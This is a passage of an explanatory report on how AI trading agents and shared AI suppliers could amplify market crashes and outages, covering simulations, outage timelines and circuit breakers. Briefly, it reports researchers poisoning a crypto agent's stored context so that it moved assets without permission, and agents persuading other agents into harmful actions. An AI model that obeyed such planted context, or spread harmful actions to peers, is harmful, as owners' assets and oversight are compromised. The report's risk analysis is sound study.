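The loop gains, which the paper does not give, follow from the multiplier 1/(1 − g) on the assumption that feedback caused the whole increase. The fall was 11.6 per cent with 800 Gemini agents, and Luna agents did not deepen the fall.

These agents had no debts and no margin requirement. They sold because the model treated a falling price and a loss as reasons to sell, so agents can amplify a crash even when no hard constraint forces them to sell. The damage was limited because each agent could sell its holding only once, and buyers who knew the stock's value never ran out of money. The damage could be greater in a market where such buyers also borrowed.

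The speed and timing of the agents' decisions strongly affected the price. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the price fell by 35.9 per cent. After the fake headline, 400 agents pushed the price down by at least 5 per cent in every run, although they held only 120,000 shares between them. An outside seller who sold that many shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6 per cent. When the agents' decision cycles varied between one and ten minutes, which spread out their orders, the price fell by at least 5 per cent in only 13 per cent of the headline runs, but with 600 agents it did so in 97 per cent.

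Mixing the three models reduced the fall after the outside sale from 17.3 to 12.8 per cent, because a third of the agents now ran Luna and did not react to prices. Mixing them did not prevent the crash after the bad headline, because all three models sell on bad news.

The simulated stock is thinly traded, so a few hundred agents could move its price. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to crash the price in every run. According to Wang and Saxena, the American broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agent trading accounts by September 2026, so 1,500 is about 1 per cent of them. But all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and react to the headline in the same way, and nobody has shown that Robinhood's customers do.

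### Could AI agents make markets calmer?

Human traders also panic and follow crowds, so replacing them with AI agents that do so less could make markets calmer. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. Ross and colleagues' agents also kept prices closer to true values when they had good information.

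A trader herds, in the usual sense, when it copies others despite what its own information suggests. Less herding does not rule out crowded sales, because agents that ignore one another can still sell together if they all read the same false report. Agents should be less useful the more their information overlaps, and least useful when they all receive the same news feed.

Research on price bubbles is also mixed. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, cite earlier studies in which older language models formed fewer bubbles than people. They tested 15 models themselves, in groups of six that repeatedly forecast the price of an asset with a fundamental value of 60. The forecasts set the price by the rule

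price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If every forecast rises by 1, the price rises by 0.95, so the feedback is slightly too weak to sustain itself. If all the agents expect the price to stay where it is, it drifts back towards 60. But if they expect a rise to continue, they raise their forecasts by more than the price just rose, and a bubble can form.

Some advanced models kept the price near 60. With others, the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds, forming bubbles like those in experiments with people. Groups that mixed models were hard to predict, because the same group could be stable in one run and form repeated bubbles in the next. Some advanced models that valued the asset correctly in groups of the same model began to follow the trend when grouped with trend-followers. This could increase both their profits and price volatility. A model that keeps prices stable when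 tested only with copies of itself may therefore not stabilize a market that contains other models.

AI agents might also help by buying when other traders withdraw. The best evidence for this in Wang and Saxena's study is that Gemini agents bought after prices fell. But 400 Gemini agents still deepened the outside crash slightly, from 9.2 to 10.8 per cent, because some sold once they were losing money. Heavy trading is not evidence that agents are helping, either. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), another experiment with language-model traders, trading volume peaked at about the same time as the price, so the trading did not seem to correct the bubble.

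### Crypto markets and automatic liquidation

Crypto markets enforce some limits through code. On a typical lending platform, a borrower locks up cryptocurrency as collateral for a loan. If the collateral's value falls too close to the debt, a program lets others repay the loan and take the collateral, often to sell it. Suppose a borrower locks up a coin worth $150, borrows $100, and faces liquidation once the debt reaches 80 per cent of the coin's value. That happens when the coin's price falls to $125, a threshold anyone can calculate from the public loan record.

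This lets a trader estimate part of the loop gain in advance. Suppose that each $1 fall in price forces the sale of 1,000 coins, and that selling 1,000 coins lowers the price by 60 cents, so the loop gain is 0.6. If loans cluster at one price, so that the next $1 fall forces the sale of 2,000 coins, the loop gain rises to 1.2 and each fall causes a larger one until the cluster runs out. In crypto lending, a trader using the leverage formula can look up how much others would have to sell, which it would usually have to guess in a stock market. It still has to estimate how far those sales would move the price, and it may not be able to see loans on private exchanges.

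When liquidation thresholds are public, buyers can have money ready for the sales, as they did in 1929. But a trader who has bet on a fall can also push the price towards a large cluster of thresholds and profit from the liquidations. AI agents could do either faster than people. Agents that read the same data might also all sell just before they expect the liquidations to start.

In a simulated market for ordinary shares, Wang and Saxena gave agents stop-loss orders that took effect at a loss of 3 per cent. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their thresholds. The result shows what forced selling can do at its worst, but it is not a forecast for crypto liquidations, where thresholds vary between loans and the buyers of collateral expect a profit.

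Wang and Saxena also note that crypto transfers are final and take effect within seconds, which leaves little time to correct a mistake. They cite an attack in which researchers manipulated the stored context of a widely used crypto agent and made it transfer assets without permission. An attacker who did this to many agents could start a wave of sales even if none of the agents had reached a limit.

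### How much agents trade and what authorities fear

In a speech on 30 June 2026, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same triggers, as Seers (2026) reported. Her concern is close to what Ross and colleagues simulated, since both involve a shared reaction more than a spiral of forced sales. Breeden also thought it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", she said, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

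The evidence that agents already trade on a large scale is much weaker. Breeden cited a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52 per cent of finance firms said they used agentic AI. But she said that in trading, firms mostly use it for lower-risk operational tasks. In April, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee thought that firms had not yet deployed agentic tools in ways that would present systemic risk, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) and the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

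*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites a much larger estimate, that machine-learning algorithms account for 60 to 70 per cent of share trading in major markets. The estimate is weak evidence about AI agents like those in these experiments. The earlier draft of *Ex Machina* cites a similar share for algorithmic trading in the United States in 2009, long before anyone traded with language models.

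The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expects the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*. The committee asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British markets, to do more work on agents in payments and trading. The Bank is also simulating herding that could amplify a sell-off, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

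Two economists at the European Stability Mechanism, which lends to euro-area governments in difficulty, warn that AI-powered retail investing could encourage herding and cause liquidity crises, according to Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis*. The Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee, who do not speak for the institution, see dependence on one underlying model as the main danger, because adding more agents does not dilute a flaw they all share. They recommend limiting that dependence before a crisis. Ross and colleagues' results suggest that limiting each model's market share would not be enough if the strongest models from different companies react alike.

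Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect data on the types of AI that investors use, because the two types they studied failed in different ways. Supervisors would also need to know whether agents at different firms trade together. Economists already have measures for this, such as the correlation between traders' positions, but none of the studies in the *AI Agent Observability in Finance* survey applied them to live trading by AI agents.

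## How an outage spreads through shared suppliers

Agents at different companies can fail together because they buy from the same suppliers, even if they hold different assets and never communicate. Sometimes agents that look independent all depend on one model, cloud or network, and they stop working when it fails. At other times, one supplier fails and its customers overload rival suppliers by switching to them.

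### Backups that share a supplier

Suppose a company's agents switch to a second model provider whenever the first one fails, and each provider is down 1 per cent of the time. If the two fail independently, both are down 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if half of each provider's downtime comes from a data centre that both rent, both are down about 0.5 per cent of the time, or 44 hours a year. The company could not tell from its own records which case applied until the data centre failed.

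An OpenAI outage on 23 July 2026 began at a supplier that OpenAI's customers never deal with. According to OpenAI, an infrastructure provider was doing routine network maintenance when its system extended the work to more devices than intended and removed routes that carried traffic into and out of a region. Requests between OpenAI's services and the systems they rely on failed or timed out. ChatGPT, the API and Codex all had errors, so Codex was of little use as a fallback for the API.

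About three and a half hours later, the services had begun to recover, but then the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, began dropping traffic in other regions. Engineers ended this second wave by having the defences lifted and the network limits raised, which suggests that legitimate traffic had exceeded the limits. The incident lasted nearly seven hours.

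### A floor under the risk of a large fleet

Nagaraj and Lee prove that a fleet of agents with a shared model can't reduce risk the way insurers and banks do, by spreading it over many customers whose misfortunes are unrelated. In the simplest version of their fleet model, agents don't respond to each other. Each agent's own random harm averages μ. The shared model fails with probability p in each period, and a failure adds M to the fleet's average harm.

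Because individual harms average out in a very large fleet, the average harm is μ in a normal period and M + μ when the model fails. Nagaraj and Lee measure the risk by expected shortfall, the average over the worst outcomes. If the worst outcomes are a fraction α of all periods, and p is no larger than α, the expected shortfall approaches

floor = Mp/α + μ

Suppose M is 50, p is 2 per cent, μ is 1 and α is 5 per cent. The average harm over all periods is 2, but the floor on the expected shortfall is 21. Of the worst five periods in a hundred, two have a harm of 51 and three have a harm of 1, so their average is 21. Without the shared failure, the expected shortfall would be 1. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, so the floor is the same for a million agents as for ten thousand.

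Nagaraj and Lee prove that, for irreversible actions, the part of the floor due to the shared failure is proportional to the fraction of agents exposed to it. Moving half of the agents off the shared model would halve that part. But the proof assumes that the agents that move are no longer exposed to any common failure. In practice, they would probably move to another shared model that also fails sometimes.

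The following table, which is not in the paper, shows the difference this makes. It uses the same numbers as before but divides a very large fleet equally among several models, each of which fails independently 2 per cent of the time.

| Models in the fleet | Chance that at least one fails | Average harm when exactly one fails | Average over the worst 5% of periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 51 | 21 |
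| 2 | 4% | 26 | 21 |
| 5 | 10% | 11 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 18% | 6 | 7.7 |

Adding a second model does not lower the expected shortfall, because bad periods are about half as severe but come about twice as often, and all of them still fall within the worst 5 per cent. It does make the whole fleet far less likely to stop at once, which may matter more to a hospital or a bank than the average of its worst periods. With five models, both measures improve. But if all five run in the same cloud, an outage of that cloud is again a common failure, with its own M and p.

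Running different models also doesn't help if the agents make each other worse. Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that agents defer more to their peers under stress, which would create a floor even if every agent in a fleet ran a different model. Splitting the fleet into groups that face separate conditions would lower this floor, but they concede that nobody can partition a disorder that affects a whole market.

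### When a fault spreads from agent to agent

A fault can also start at a single agent and travel through whatever agents have in common, such as tools, passwords or data. Nagaraj and Lee represent these dependencies as a graph in which each agent has c links on average, placed at random. Each link passes on a fault with probability q, so an affected agent in a large fleet affects about β = cq others. If β is below 1, the fault reaches only a few agents. If it is above 1, the fault may reach a large share S of the fleet, given by

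S = 1 − e^(−βS)

The equation follows from the probability that an agent escapes the fault. If a share S of the fleet is affected, an agent has on average βS links that would pass the fault to it. When links are random, the probability of having no such links is e^(−βS), which equals the share of the fleet that escapes, 1 − S.

If each agent has five links and each link has a 30 per cent chance of transmitting a fault, β is 1.5 and S is 58 per cent. A fault that starts at a random agent also has a 58 per cent chance of spreading this far, and otherwise dies out early. Outbreaks are smaller just above the threshold. When β is 1.1, S is 18 per cent.

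Diversity can prevent a large outbreak. If a fault that affects one model often leaves another unharmed, q might fall from 30 to 15 per cent, which would lower β to 0.75, and the fault would die out. Segmentation, or dividing the fleet into groups with no links between them, limits the damage. With four equal groups whose members have as many links as before, a fault that starts in one group reaches at most about 15 per cent of the fleet.

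That limit applies only to a fault with a single starting point. An attacker who compromises an agent in each group can still reach 58 per cent. A flaw in a model that all four groups use is present everywhere from the start, so it doesn't have to spread. Isolating the groups from each other may therefore protect an operator well against a fault that starts in one group, but not against one that starts in all of them.

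Operators can also miss some of the links between agents. An agent that has gone wrong may persuade others to take the same harmful action just by writing to them. Nagaraj and Lee show that spread through persuasion adds to spread through technical links. If technical links give a β of 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, neither could sustain an outbreak alone, but their total of 1.2 exceeds the threshold, and the outbreak can reach 31 per cent of the fleet. Separating the agents' computer systems would not stop the persuasion.

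This model fits supplier outages only loosely. It links agents at random, so no agent is much more important than any other, whereas thousands of real agents may depend on a single cloud provider. The model also fixes the chance that one failure causes another, but in a supplier outage that chance can change. When a failed supplier's customers move to its rivals, the rivals can handle the extra load until their spare capacity runs out, and then they may all fail at once.

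### When customers move to the surviving suppliers

Suppose an industry has three providers, each of which can handle 100 units of traffic and receives 75. Each seems safe because a quarter of its capacity is free. Then one fails, and its customers split equally between the other two, which each receive 75 + 37.5 = 112.5 units. If a provider fails when its load exceeds its capacity, both of these fail too, so a fault at one company stops the whole industry.

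The safe level follows from the same calculation. Let n equal providers each have capacity C and load L. After one fails, the total load nL falls on n − 1 providers, so each receives nL/(n − 1). This is within capacity only if

L ≤ C × (n − 1)/n

To survive one failure, two providers can run at no more than half of their capacity, three at two thirds, four at three quarters and ten at nine tenths. For n providers to survive two failures at once, the limit is (n − 2)/n, or one third for three providers.

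The rule assumes that displaced customers spread out evenly. If they all have the same backup provider, its load doubles to 2L, so the safe load is half of capacity however many providers there are. Suppose one of three providers fails when each is carrying 60 units. An even split would leave the other two with 90 each. If all the displaced customers choose the same backup, its load rises to 120 and it fails, leaving the last provider with all 180. Ezaki and colleagues observed the same crowding between two servers, but here the rejected work can bring down the next supplier.

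Providers of unequal size need more spare capacity than equal ones, because the total load has to fit within the capacity that remains when the largest one fails. Three providers with capacities of 150, 100 and 50 units can safely carry a total of 150 units, compared with 200 if each had a capacity of 100. If one provider has half of an industry's capacity, the industry has to leave half of its total capacity idle to survive the loss of that provider.

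Switching providers can also create extra work, because an agent in the middle of a long task has to send its whole history to a provider that has stored none of it. If each displaced call takes 50 per cent more work than usual, the highest load at which three equal providers can absorb the loss of one falls from 67 to 57 per cent of capacity.

The rule is too strict in other ways, because not every customer moves. In the example with loads of 75, the survivors stay within capacity if less than two thirds of the displaced traffic reaches them. Rate limits help keep that share down, because customers with a small allowance at their backup provider can't send it all their traffic. This protects the provider but leaves the customers' agents waiting. An overloaded provider may also stay up if it can refuse the excess requests with little computation. The two survivors would then serve 200 of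 the 225 units, and only 11 per cent of requests would fail.

OpenAI had a small version of this problem on 19 July 2026. It reported that cloud maintenance made one copy of a regional database unavailable, and the remaining capacity in the region could not handle the full load. Database requests slowed or failed, stored answers became less useful, and the load on dependent services rose. Automatic rerouting did not move enough traffic out of the region, so protective controls began to reject requests. Recovery began about 40 minutes after the trouble started, when engineers manually redirected traffic to regions with spare capacity. OpenAI now plans to check that its services can withstand the loss of a database copy, an application of the (n − 1)/n rule.

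GitHub's overload on 6 August also came from traffic that moved between sites of one company. A single operator can see the load at every site and choose where to send traffic. Nobody does this across competing providers, and neither they nor their customers know how much spare capacity the other providers have. However, a company can reroute all its own traffic automatically, while a customer can move to a competitor only if it has an account there and software that works with both providers.

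### Three chatbots fail on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages within a few hours. Walker noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to fail at once. The timeline below, in Pacific time, combines the companies' statements and status pages, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

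| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 6.25 am | 9.16 am | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 6.30 am | About 10.05 am | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 7.43 am | 8.17 am, with more errors later that morning | A routing error |

Claude and Grok may well have failed for the same reason. Their problems began within minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologised to unnamed "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage. Anthropic, which develops Claude, is one of SpaceXAI's partners. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis equivalent to about 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

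But nobody has confirmed the connection. Engadget reported that Anthropic had not said whether its problem was related to the data centre. If Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, Grok must run mostly on other machines, so the fault would have had to affect something both groups of machines share, such as a power supply or a network. Claude also recovered about 50 minutes before Grok. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's status updates, shows that the company identified a cause within about 15 minutes of its first notice. By 8.25 am, only two of its models still had problems. Anthropic could have lost processors and partly made up for them elsewhere, or it could have had a separate fault of its own.

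The deal may have made Anthropic more dependent on Memphis. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that the extra capacity would let Anthropic raise its customers' usage limits. Once customers use those higher limits, the new processors are no longer spare. If Anthropic then lost them, it would have to meet higher demand with no more capacity than it had before the deal.

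OpenAI's trouble started more than an hour later, and some people on X suggested that users of Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, but OpenAI fixed the routing error at 8.17 am, when Claude and Grok were both still having trouble. If displaced users had caused the first round of errors, the pressure should have continued for at least another hour. Those users might have contributed to the later errors or exposed a weakness in the routing, but ITPro presents the idea only as speculation. OpenAI's traffic figures could settle the question by showing whether requests rose sharply before the errors began.

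A single cloud failure probably did not cause all three outages. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their clouds that day, and Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the internet's traffic, said its services were operating normally. At least part of the overlap may be due to chance, and how likely that is depends strongly on how often each service fails. If three unrelated services each have a noticeable fault on one day in ten, all three will have one on the same day about once in three years. If they each have one on three days in ten, this will happen about ten times a year.

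The advice that followed the outage could make it more likely that displaced customers overload other providers. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies should use several models and prepare fallbacks. This is sensible for one company, but if most companies set their agents to switch automatically, nearly all of a failed provider's traffic could reach its rivals within seconds. In the example with loads of 75, the remaining providers can handle half of the failed provider's traffic but fail if they receive all of it.

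### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 16 November, Microsoft's email service failed worldwide, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States, United Airlines delayed departures, and customers of the bank JPMorgan Chase had trouble with their accounts. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, concluded that the outages were probably unconnected. Many people had suspected a common cause, perhaps an attack by AI agents, but Walker found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking.

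The explanations for the outages differ. Chase blamed an internal software bug that delayed transactions with other banks, and United cited an unspecified technology problem. The FAA said that a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) traces the flight stop to a newly installed router at a small radar facility in Arkansas. Nobody could yet say whether the cause was a defect in the router, tampering, or human error.

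One bad week of outages is weak evidence of a common cause, because unrelated failures sometimes fall close together by chance. Walker reports that Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints, recorded more outages in the seven days to 16 November than in any other week of the past year. It also received the most complaints that week, nearly 6 million from the United States. But over 30 days it recorded only three major outages, compared with a typical five.

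The companies may still have been under a common pressure, because AI models now find security flaws so fast that companies are hurrying to fix them. Barmann reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had to deploy fixes at once instead of testing them as carefully as before. Companies also now often install fixes in the middle of the week instead of on weekend nights, when few people are online. These changes could make unrelated systems fail more often in the same months, but they would not make one company's outage cause another's.

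Microsoft's outage, by contrast, was a cascade within one company. Microsoft (2026) attributes it to a hidden defect in a version of Windows on the gateway servers that connect users to its email service. Under heavy load, the defect made the servers stop responding. On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had also moved to the same gateways. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically redistributed traffic.

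Redistributing traffic normally keeps a service running, but in the Outlook outage it added load to servers with the same defect. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers in a key gateway had stopped responding, according to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026). If all their traffic had gone to the remaining servers, each would have received more than five times its usual share. A containment system also failed, according to *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026). Walker says the load overwhelmed servers as they were recovering, which resembles the collapses that retries cause inside other services.

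Microsoft says that without the defect, the gateways could have handled all three conditions together, so their nominal spare capacity was sufficient. But the (n − 1)/n rule depends on the load at which a server fails, and the defect had lowered that load on every affected server. Extra servers of the same kind gave little protection, because the shared software weakened them all and the redirected traffic then pushed them over their limits.

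Spiker reports that the defect arrived with a software change that Microsoft began to install in July, and that the change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The rush to install security fixes in November therefore can't have introduced the defect. Microsoft's laboratory tests had not revealed the true limit. They used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines, and the defect was worse on machines with more processing cores.

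The failure also spread to services that depend on email. Microsoft lists more than a dozen affected products, including Teams, the Copilot assistant, file storage and the security software Defender. An agent that reads email, opens files and schedules meetings would have lost several of its tools at once. But none of the explanations for the November outages involves AI agents competing for capacity. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that cascading failures have happened for decades.

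### Who depends on whom

Buying from several AI companies gives a customer less protection if those companies buy from each other. Anthropic rents processors from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, and also relies on infrastructure from Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft, according to ITPro. Using several suppliers should make it less likely that one failure will stop Claude completely. But Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok may not be independent backups, and an outage at a large cloud provider could affect both Claude and the customer's own software.

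Customers can rarely check whether their AI providers share suppliers. Dai argued that when several providers fail together without explaining why, companies cannot work out how concentrated their dependencies are or how likely the failure is to recur. A useful list of suppliers would include the data centres and networks behind each model as well as the companies the customer has contracts with. It would also need to stay current, because Anthropic had depended on Memphis for only four months when the September outage occurred.

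*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, extends the concern to public infrastructure. It describes AI becoming essential to running power grids, transport and communications, while hundreds of billions of dollars of expected AI investment are concentrated in a handful of private companies. The paper also notes that AI itself needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications, so a power failure that shut down data centres could disable some of the tools grid operators would use to restore power. The researchers expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when those tools stop working.

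## How trading halts work on stock exchanges

Since 1988, American stock exchanges have had rules that stop all trading when the market falls too far in a day. Regulators introduced them after the crash of October 1987. These rules are an example of a circuit breaker, a mechanism that automatically slows or stops activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A trading halt can interrupt a liquidity spiral, but traders who see a halt coming may sell sooner to avoid being caught in it.

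### Triggers, pauses and reopenings

The table gives the main designs in the United States and Europe, including a margin rule that aims to weaken spirals without stopping trade.

| Rule | Trigger | Action and duration | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt, levels 1 and 2 | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous close between 9.30 am and 3.25 pm | All stock trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Each stock reopens with an auction |
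| US market-wide halt, level 3 | The S&P 500 falls 20% at any time in the trading day | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Normal opening the next day |
| US price band for one stock | The price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | The stock stops trading for five minutes | Auction |
| European volatility interruption | A trade would take place too far from the last trade or the last auction price | Continuous trading stops for a time that varies by exchange | Auction, then continuous trading |
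| Margin buffer | Calculated margins rise sharply | The lender uses up extra margin it collected earlier | The lender rebuilds the buffer in calmer markets |

Levels 1 and 2 can each stop the market only once a day, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). If prices keep falling after a halt at 7 per cent, the next halt comes at 13 per cent.

Regulators have had trouble choosing these thresholds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American markets, gives the history in its order *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2022). The first thresholds were drops of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, which in 1988 meant about 12 and 19 per cent. By 1996 share prices had risen, and the same drops meant only 4.5 and 7 per cent. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but on 27 October 1997 a fall of 4.5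 per cent still stopped trading for half an hour. When trading resumed, the market fell through the second threshold, at 7.2 per cent. Regulators then moved to 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and the flash crash of 2010 missed the lowest by one percentage point. The present levels date from 2012, and the SEC made them permanent in 2022.

A single stock can collapse while the index barely moves, so each American stock also has a price band. For most stocks, the band extends 5, 10 or 20 per cent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020, *Market impacts of circuit breakers*). The band moves with that average, so a stock can still fall a long way in steps. The *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the exchanges' own review, found no need to change the widths.

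Night trading will have looser rules. Some exchanges have won approval to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, and overnight price bands are due to start on 6 December 2026. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan* (2026), the band is based on two prices, the official close and the last trade as of 7.45 pm. It runs from 20 per cent below the lower price to 20 per cent above the higher. A stock that closed at $100 and last traded at $90 could therefore trade between $72 and $120. A stock that reaches the edge of the band is not paused automatically. The exchange may decide to halt it, and any halt lasts for the rest of the night session.

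Most of these rules end the halt with an auction. Buyers and sellers submit orders during the pause, and the exchange picks the price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose buyers want 100 shares at $98, 400 at $95 and 1,000 at $92, while sellers offer 1,000, 500 and 200 shares at those prices. The exchange could match 100 shares at $98, 400 at $95 or 200 at $92, so the stock reopens at $95. The auction lets sellers reach all the buyers who arrive during the pause, whereas a hurried seller in continuous trading can reach only the buyers present at that moment.

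Margin rules act directly on the spiral. In the markets for futures and similar contracts, a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and collects margin from both. The European Union's 2013 rules gave clearing houses three ways to keep margins from jumping in a crisis. They could collect 25 per cent more than their models required and draw on that buffer later. They could give past periods of stress at least a quarter of the weight in the margin calculation. Or they could set a minimum margin based on ten years of price history.

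Brunnermeier and Pedersen's worked example suggests how much the second method might help. After the speculators lost $150, the loop gain at a price of $120 was about 2.4. If the financier bases a quarter of the margin on a fixed stress figure of $44, each further dollar of decline raises the margin by 52 cents instead of 70. The loop gain then falls to about 1.5, which is still enough for prices to run away. The margin at $120 is also higher from the start, at $34 instead of $30, so the speculators can carry only 22 shares instead of 25.

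### What a halt can do in a spiral

According to BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*, a committee that reported after the 1987 crash wanted a "time-out" in which exchanges could publicise the imbalance between buy and sell orders and attract buyers looking for value. *Critical Market Crashes* reports a second argument for halts, that brokers need time to reach their clients and get instructions or more margin.

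Both arguments can be expressed in terms of the loop gain for traders who borrow, which depends on how far their sales move the price and how many of them have to sell. Suppose the loop gain is 1. If enough buyers arrive during the halt to halve each sale's effect on the price, the gain drops to 0.5. If the owners of a quarter of the holdings also find cash elsewhere and no longer have to sell, it drops to about 0.38.

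How much a trading halt helps depends on how quickly buyers and cash can arrive. Five seconds was enough in the futures market in 2010, but British pension schemes needed days to move their money in 2022, and a 15-minute pause would hardly have helped them. There is some evidence that slower traders use the time. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality in High Frequency Markets*, Gillet, Ligot and Veryzhenko (2024) found that slower traders supplied liquidity around halts and began to reverse price movements, while high-frequency traders stopped acting as market-makers and traded more aggressively in the direction prices were already moving.

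A halt helps less when the news really is bad. Prices have to fall anyway, and the pause only delays the fall, as Guillaumie and colleagues point out. The pause may also distort prices. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied S&P 500 futures that stopped trading immediately after economic announcements. Prices then systematically missed the level the news justified, mostly by overshooting it. An exchange that watches only the price cannot tell panic from news when the price crosses the threshold.

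### Why traders might sell before a halt

The main objection to halts is the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before trading stops and so push the price to the threshold that triggers the halt. Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. Some traders have to sell for reasons unrelated to the price and would normally spread their sales over time, but they sell sooner as a halt gets closer.

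The rush to sell before a halt could feed on itself. Suppose that selling everything at once costs a trader 0.5 per cent more than selling gradually, and that being locked in by a halt would cost 3 per cent. Selling at once is then worthwhile if the chance of a halt is above one in six. Each trader who decides the chance is that high sells, which lowers the price, makes a halt more likely and leads other traders to sell too. The possibility of a halt therefore adds a feedback loop to any that were already driving the price down.

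*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result in a model where nobody urgently needs cash. Investors dislike owning shares they cannot sell if more bad news arrives during the halt, so they try to reduce their holdings beforehand, and the price falls until someone else will take the shares. In an earlier version of the model, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that the mere existence of the circuit breaker makes prices more volatile, which raises the chance of reaching the threshold.

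Other traders have a reason to hold back. Someone who knows that a share is overpriced can profit by selling it, but a halt would interrupt the trade. Brogaard and Roshak (2016) found that informed traders did hold back, according to Guillaumie and colleagues, who argue that this restraint encouraged market-makers to stay in the market.

### Tests of the magnet effect

The effect is hard to test because a market close to its threshold has already fallen a long way, and big falls tend to be followed by more big moves with or without a circuit breaker.

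Chen and colleagues studied individual trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. According to MIT Sloan's summary, as the market approached the nearest threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, sharp falls became more likely and trading volume grew. These findings agree with the researchers' model, though frightened traders might produce much the same pattern without a threshold.

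Brogaard and Roshak had a better comparison because regulators introduced circuit breakers for American stocks in stages, so for a time only some stocks had them. The researchers found no magnet effect, and extreme price moves became rarer and smaller in the stocks with circuit breakers.

Daily price limits stop a stock from trading beyond a set distance from the previous close, and studies differ on whether stocks are drawn more strongly towards the upper limit or the lower one. According to Guillaumie and colleagues, Cho and others (2003) found that Taiwanese stocks accelerated towards their upper limit, with only weak evidence for the lower one. Nath (2005) found that trading in India sped up near the lower limit but not the upper. Limits on single stocks may also interact with market-wide halts. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined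 a small group of stocks that hit their upper limits during a market collapse. It found that, on one measure, the pull of the upper limit grew sixfold when the index was within 3 per cent of the threshold for a market-wide halt.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how long each rule locks traders in. In the calculation above, if a brief pause cost the trader only 0.4 per cent, it would not be worth paying 0.5 per cent to sell early, even if the halt were certain. The pauses that Brogaard and Roshak studied last minutes. Traders in China faced a closure for the rest of the day, which gave them a much stronger reason to sell early.

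### China, January 2016

The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, lost 45 per cent between June and August 2015. In response, regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5 per cent move in either direction would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move would close the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5 per cent threshold at 1.12 pm and trading halted for 15 minutes. By 1.33 pm the index had fallen 7 per cent, and the market closed. On 7 January the first halt came at 9.42 am and the second at 9.58 am, about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule from the next day, when the index rose 2 per cent. The market lost more than 10 per cent in the four days the circuit breaker was in force.

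In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues compared jumps in index futures prices during those four days with jumps during the previous ten trading days. Jumps are sudden moves too large to be part of ordinary volatility.

| CSI 300 futures | Before the rule | With the rule |
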